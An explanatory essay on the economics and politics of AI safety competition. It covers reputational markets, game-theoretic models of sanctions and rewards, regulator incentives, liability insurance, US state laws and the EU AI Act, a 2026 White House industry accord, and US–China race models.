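Rönn would have suppliers and investors do much of the policing. In *The Great Bootstrap* (2024), Rönn proposes reputational markets, in which people bet on the good or harm that a company will do. They might bet on whether an AI developer will enable a major terrorist attack in the next year. The market would combine the forecasts into a single score, weighted by what participants say they value. If the developer's safety team resigned, traders could lower the score without waiting for an attack.

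Traders need facts, so participants would also vote on what a company should disclose. Publishing that information would temporarily raise the company's score, and withholding it would lower the score by more as the bet's closing date approached.

To make companies care about their scores, Rönn suggests that a company's score should fall when it deals with a low-scoring partner. In his example, the chipmaker TSMC stops supplying an irresponsible AI developer because it fears losing access to machines from ASML, which makes equipment for producing advanced chips. ASML in turn worries about pension funds. Those in wealthy countries manage $51 trillion, enough for their preferences to matter throughout the supply chain.

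Cutting off careless developers could work unusually well in AI, where developers depend on very few chip suppliers. But pension funds profit when the AI companies they invest in grow quickly, so they may not want to cut off a careless one. An agreement among suppliers to boycott a developer could also raise antitrust problems.

Catastrophes are also hard to bet on. Because they are rare, most bets would end without one, and traders would learn little about which forecast was better. After a large enough disaster, the winners might be unable to collect. Bets on smaller failures, such as stolen model weights, would give quicker feedback but could miss the risks that matter most.

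### Safety claims without substance

Reputation fails most easily when a developer can get credit for care without being careful. Rönn complains that existing ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct often reward policies, targets and promises over results, and that the electric car maker Tesla has scored below the oil company Shell. Different agencies' ratings have an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for credit ratings, so a company with a poor score from one agency may find a better one elsewhere.

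In a final example, real safety work costs $30 million, a convincing claim costs $1 million and a good reputation is worth $100 million. An honest developer comes out $70 million ahead. A dishonest one gains $99 million if nobody finds out and loses $1 million if somebody does. Lying is more profitable than honesty unless the chance of exposure is above 29 percent. If exposure also brings a $50 million penalty, the threshold falls to about 19 percent. Heavier penalties can partly make up for outsiders' limited ability to detect false claims.

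The public often relies on employees to learn that a company has broken a pledge. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, and it became public only in May 2024, ten months later, that the company had broken the promise. That same month, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recount, Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the report. Such contracts make false claims harder to expose, because the employees best able to disprove them cannot speak freely.

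Penalties for broken pledges give developers a reason to promise nothing. Customers and investors can counter this by treating silence as a bad sign, as the Future of Life Institute partly does by rewarding disclosure in its grades. Developers may then make promises too vague to break. For example, Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" pausing when a rival is close behind, which is a hard promise to violate. A promise to employ a certain number of safety staff, or to allow a minimum period of outside testing, would be much easier to check.

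## Can regulation and agreements between states protect careful developers?

A common rule protects a careful developer by making its rivals take the same care. In the game between developers A and B, a developer that cut testing gained 3 in extra sales and lost an expected 2 to accidents, so it came out 1 ahead whatever the other did. A rule can change this incentive by altering cost, speed, the prize or liability. The table gives an invented example of each.

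| Rule | B's gain from cutting testing | Payoffs to A and B if only B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | +1 | 0 and 6 |
| Cost: a fine of 2 for cutting testing | −1 | 0 and 4 |
| Speed: nobody may release before a set date | −2 | 3 and 3 |
| Prize: the early developer gives its rival half of its extra sales | −0.5 | 1.5 and 4.5 |
| Liability: a careless developer pays for its rival's losses | −1 | 2 and 4 |

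All four rules give a developer that calculates its payoffs a reason to test. But if B breaks the rule anyway, it still does better than A under every rule except the one on speed, so selection could continue to favour it. The fine would have to be 6 to remove B's whole advantage over A. If the regulator catches only 40 percent of offenders, a fine of 2 costs them 0.8 on average, and cutting testing once again gives the higher payoff.

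### Sanctions and rewards

In the short race described earlier, a team that loses revenue for cutting corners can still win the prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies incentives that change a team's speed. A *punisher* always takes precautions and slows any opponent that doesn't, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A *rewarder* also takes precautions and speeds up opponents that do the same, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

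Punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender. Suppose an unsafe team moves at 1.5 times the speed of a safe one, and punishing slows both teams by the safe team's full speed. The punisher stops, and the unsafe team still wins but needs about 200 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth a third as much per round. Safe play with punishment is then risk-dominant when the risk exceeds 60 percent, compared with 78 percent without punishment. If punishing stops both teams, the threshold drops to 33 percent and the dilemma zone disappears.

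Punishment backfires when it is effective, places little burden on the punisher and is aimed at low risks. As in the model of pledges, safe play then spreads even where the teams would be better off taking the risk, though the public might not be.

Rewards lower the threshold only if the boost to the recipient is larger than the cost to the giver:

*p_r > 1 − (1 + boost − cost) ÷ 3s*

With a boost of 3 and a cost of 1.5, the threshold falls from 78 to 44 percent. However, a safe team that accepts rewards without giving any always does better than a rewarder, so rewarders remain rare, although they help safe teams replace unsafe ones. Rewards also don't suppress risk-taking where it is beneficial, because safe teams that give no rewards displace the rewarders and unsafe teams then displace the safe ones.

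Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that sanctions are stronger when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft. For frontier AI, rewards that speed up careful developers also add risk if, as in Gan's model, much of the danger comes from speed itself. Help with safety testing would then be a better reward than extra computing power for research.

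### Which developers to regulate first

Some developers compete in many markets and others in only a few. *To regulate or not* treats them all as equally connected, but *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places them on networks. The results hardly change when every developer has four neighbours, but unsafe play becomes much less common in the dilemma zone when a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few.

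In this model, a developer's payoff is its total from all its races, so hubs can earn far more than their neighbours, who then copy them. The hubs' advantage largely disappears if each payoff is divided by the number of races. The result therefore depends on small firms imitating large ones because they are large, which seems plausible for safety practices but is far from certain.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, this moves much of the population towards safety and barely reduces risk-taking where risk is low. In long races, it is usually enough to make the single best-connected developer safe, or 0.1 percent of the population, for everyone else to become safe too, even when the developers would earn more by taking risks.

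This supports rules that start with the largest developers. But frontier developers nearly all compete with one another, so their competition resembles the original model more than a network with a few hubs. Making one of them permanently safe might influence the many smaller firms that build on its models but might not restrain its closest rivals.

### Who makes the regulator do its job?

The models above assume that regulators enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) treats regulators as self-interested too. In its model, users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. A regulator receives funding when users adopt AI but has to pay for enforcement itself, so it always does better by not enforcing the rules, however severe the official penalties are.

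Paying regulators for each offender they catch helps only partly. Once enforcement makes developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing the rules and unsafe products return.

A better solution in the model is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record. In the main example, a regulator gains 4 from adoption and loses 0.5 by enforcing the rules. Once developers comply, regulators benefit from enforcing if more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt AI conditionally. Developers save 0.5 by ignoring the rules and lose 1.5 if punished, so with full adoption they comply when more than a third of regulators enforce. But if enforcing takes 5 from a regulator's payoff, adoption can't make up the loss, and users who insist on good regulation may go without AI even when it is fairly safe.

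Evaluating a frontier model may be closer to the expensive case, because it takes scarce experts and a great deal of computing power. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments build their own testing capacity and subsidise promising evaluators. They also want users to be able to find out which evaluations apply to which models.

Careful users have to keep checking AI companies. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which defines trust as checking a partner less often, finds that people who trust AI companies completely let those companies shift more and more risk onto their users. A regulator whose budget depends on AI adoption could also neglect dangers to non-users without losing its good reputation among users.

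### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 to 1 percent. The precaution saves society an average of $1 billion a year, but it saves a developer with $10 billion in assets only $100 million, which is less than it costs.

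Compulsory insurance for the full $100 billion can correct this if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. A fair premium would be $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it, so the developer would gain $700 million from the precaution after paying for it. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the precaution doesn't lower the developer's premium, and insurance makes the problem worse because the developer no longer risks even its own $10 billion.

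*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews evidence that some insurers have audited their customers, paid for safety research and refused cover to companies that ignored safety codes, while others have underpriced risks to gain market share or encouraged box-ticking. Its author, Cristian Trout, expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that mainly harm people other than the customer, because market pressure to prevent those accidents is weakest.

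For frontier AI, Trout recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally with one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer satisfy the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to monitor the others, much as nuclear operators monitored one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.

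The largest developers are now worth far more than $100 billion, so they could pay for most accidents. Insurance would change incentives mainly for smaller developers and for disasters that cause a trillion dollars or more in damage. Such disasters are also the hardest to price, and a single insurer might be unable to pay for one.

### Transparency laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law mainly require frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei calls them transparency laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic supported all three. Amodei says that when lawmakers couldn't yet tell what form the risks would take, detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers.

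Disclosure laws help a careful developer by making false safety claims riskier for its rivals. They don't take away the advantage of releasing early, because a company can comply by disclosing a weak safety plan and following it. The penalties are also small for the largest companies. SB 53, as passed in 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

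The EU AI Act is stricter. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's recent revenue. A developer doesn't need official approval before release, though the European Commission can order a model off the market. A careless developer can therefore still release sooner, but it has much more to lose than under the American laws.

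Amodei now wants American law to regulate AI much as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Of these proposals, it comes closest to the speed rule in the table, because a developer that skipped precautions would risk waiting longer for approval. But it controls deployment, so a company could still rush to develop internal models unless the law covered those too.

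The sponsors of the three state laws also consider those laws insufficient. In September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) used *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* to ask developers to agree immediately on a common pace of development that third parties could verify. They proposed this in addition to government action, which they expect to move more slowly than the technology.

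### The White House Accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed. When the White House unveiled it on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

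*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes the agreement's four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories are to hire their auditors by 31 December and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

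Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each laboratory still gains as much by going faster. Audits might make safety research more productive, but laboratories would use part of that improvement to speed up. If a month of safety research yielded 25 percent more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if laboratories kept the same pace, but only to 66 percent once they sped up in response. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still not limit the laboratories' speed.

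The strongest reply is that a rule can save many lives without slowing anyone. In Gan's own model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 18-point cut from one laboratory slowing to the coordinated pace. The model also assumes that laboratories can't respond to one another over time. In practice, audits could reveal whether rivals are being careful, the information that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to pace themselves.

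This reply is persuasive about risk, but less so about the position of careful developers. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so rivals may learn little from them. It also doesn't require a company to delay a model after a bad audit. If companies choose their own auditors, lenient auditors may win clients, as they did in emissions testing. Published results and government-assigned auditors would address these weaknesses without a speed limit.

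### Three objections to common rules

Critics of AI regulation often accuse large developers of supporting rules to keep out competitors. The accusation has some basis, because the same compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. A $20 million annual compliance programme would take 20 percent of revenue at a developer that earns $100 million a year, but about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's at its recent rate. Anthropic has also promised substantial money to promote its own legislative proposal, and the Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards that later entrants may have to follow. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

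Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as Amodei's proposal does by applying only above a threshold of computing power. But a rule that protects incumbents can also reduce danger. In Gan's model, a race between two laboratories is less dangerous than one between three, so keeping a competitor out would lower the risk even as customers faced higher prices. It is more useful to ask whether a rule also binds the companies that proposed it, and whether they would have done the required work anyway.

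Strict rules may also push companies to move elsewhere, a possibility that Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out. They suggest modelling regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands, where developers can move between blocs and regulators can copy more successful neighbours. Moving helps a developer less when a law applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's does, because a company based elsewhere must still comply or give up its European customers. But the law does little to restrain dangerous research that never leads to a product sold in Europe.

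The third objection is that rules slow careful developers most, because careless ones ignore them. This is a serious problem when enforcement is weak. If developer A spends an extra 1 on paperwork to comply and B escapes detection, the rule widens the gap it was meant to close. Good enforcement reverses the effect, since a careful developer already does most of the required work and a careless one has to catch up. For example, SB 53 probably cost Anthropic little, because the company had maintained a public safety policy since 2023.

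### "China won't stop"

A national rule can't bind foreign rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the United States can't pause AI development because China won't. Tan makes a similar argument mathematically in *The Suicide Region* (later retitled *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*).

In the model, two countries race to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy wins nearly everything. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer equally. Suppose deployment costs 8, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cause each country a loss of 100. The table shows how valuable the prize must be before deployment makes sense from different points of view.

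| Comparison | Formula | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better than letting the rival deploy | *I ÷ π* | 10 |
| Better for that country than no deployment at all | *(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π* | 35 |
| Better for both countries together than no deployment | *(I + 2(1 − π)D) ÷ π* | 60 |

Here *I* is the cost of deployment, *π* the probability that the AI is safe and *D* the loss from a catastrophe. If the prize is worth 20, a country that deploys expects to lose 12. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects to lose 20, so it deploys. Tan calls the range of prize values between 10 and 35 the suicide region. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 60 but leaves the lower one at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which countries race at an expected loss.

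A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival's AI has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, its expected loss from waiting is 30. It would then deploy even a worthless AI, with an expected loss of 28, to stop the rival from deploying first. This resembles Anthropic's argument that careful developers must stay at the frontier. In the model, the temptation to deploy first grows with the size of the feared disaster.

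These results depend on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If both wait, neither loses anything. The model therefore explains how fear of a rival can drive two countries into a race that both would prefer to avoid, but it doesn't show that they can't agree to stop. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, studies the choice before the race begins. Tan summarises the paper as finding that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, but he replies that the race has already started.

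In Root's models of the United States and China, powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse, but dangers that threaten both countries could create conditions for cooperation.

Bessent's argument is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against modest rules, because a country can give up part of its lead to improve safety. If American developers were six months ahead, a rule that delayed them all by two months would still leave them four months ahead. The argument also does not address proposals for a joint slowdown, in which the United States would slow down only if China did. Chinese officials could reason the same way about the United States, and each country's refusal to slow down would then confirm the other's prediction.

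### Changing the prize and checking compliance

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. The first is a deposit that a country or company loses if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. This avoids having to collect damages after a catastrophe. In the example above, the forfeited deposit would have to be 200 whenever the AI proved unsafe, twice the loss to each country. Tan admits that nobody could afford to deposit twice the losses from global ruin, but even a smaller deposit would discourage some early deployments.

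The second idea is to share the prize. If the loser received about 42 percent of it, neither country in the example would deploy before deployment made sense for the two countries jointly. Both ideas are hard to enforce. There is no authority over the United States and China that could hold a deposit, and a country that had gained overwhelming power could refuse to share.

Verification would help in the early stages. If each side could confirm that the other was years from AGI, it could take its time with safety. Near the end, verification could be destabilising, because a country that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants verification combined with prize-sharing, so that the side behind has less to fear from losing.

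Inspectors checking compliance would probably start with computing power, because large data centres are much easier to track than software. But counting chips isn't enough, since the same chips can serve customers or train stronger models. Under Gan's best common rule, laboratories would use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research, so inspectors would have to know how almost every chip was being used. A limit on very large training runs or on new data centres would be easier to verify, although it would slow development less precisely.

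Han and colleagues cite agreements on climate, timber and fisheries as evidence that sovereign states are hard to monitor and even harder to compel. An AI agreement would require monitoring fewer facilities than a fisheries treaty, but a single hidden project could do far more damage than an illegal catch. Two governments could begin with limits that each can verify for itself, then tighten them as inspections improve. They would need to start well before either was close to AGI, so that they had time to detect cheating and respond.
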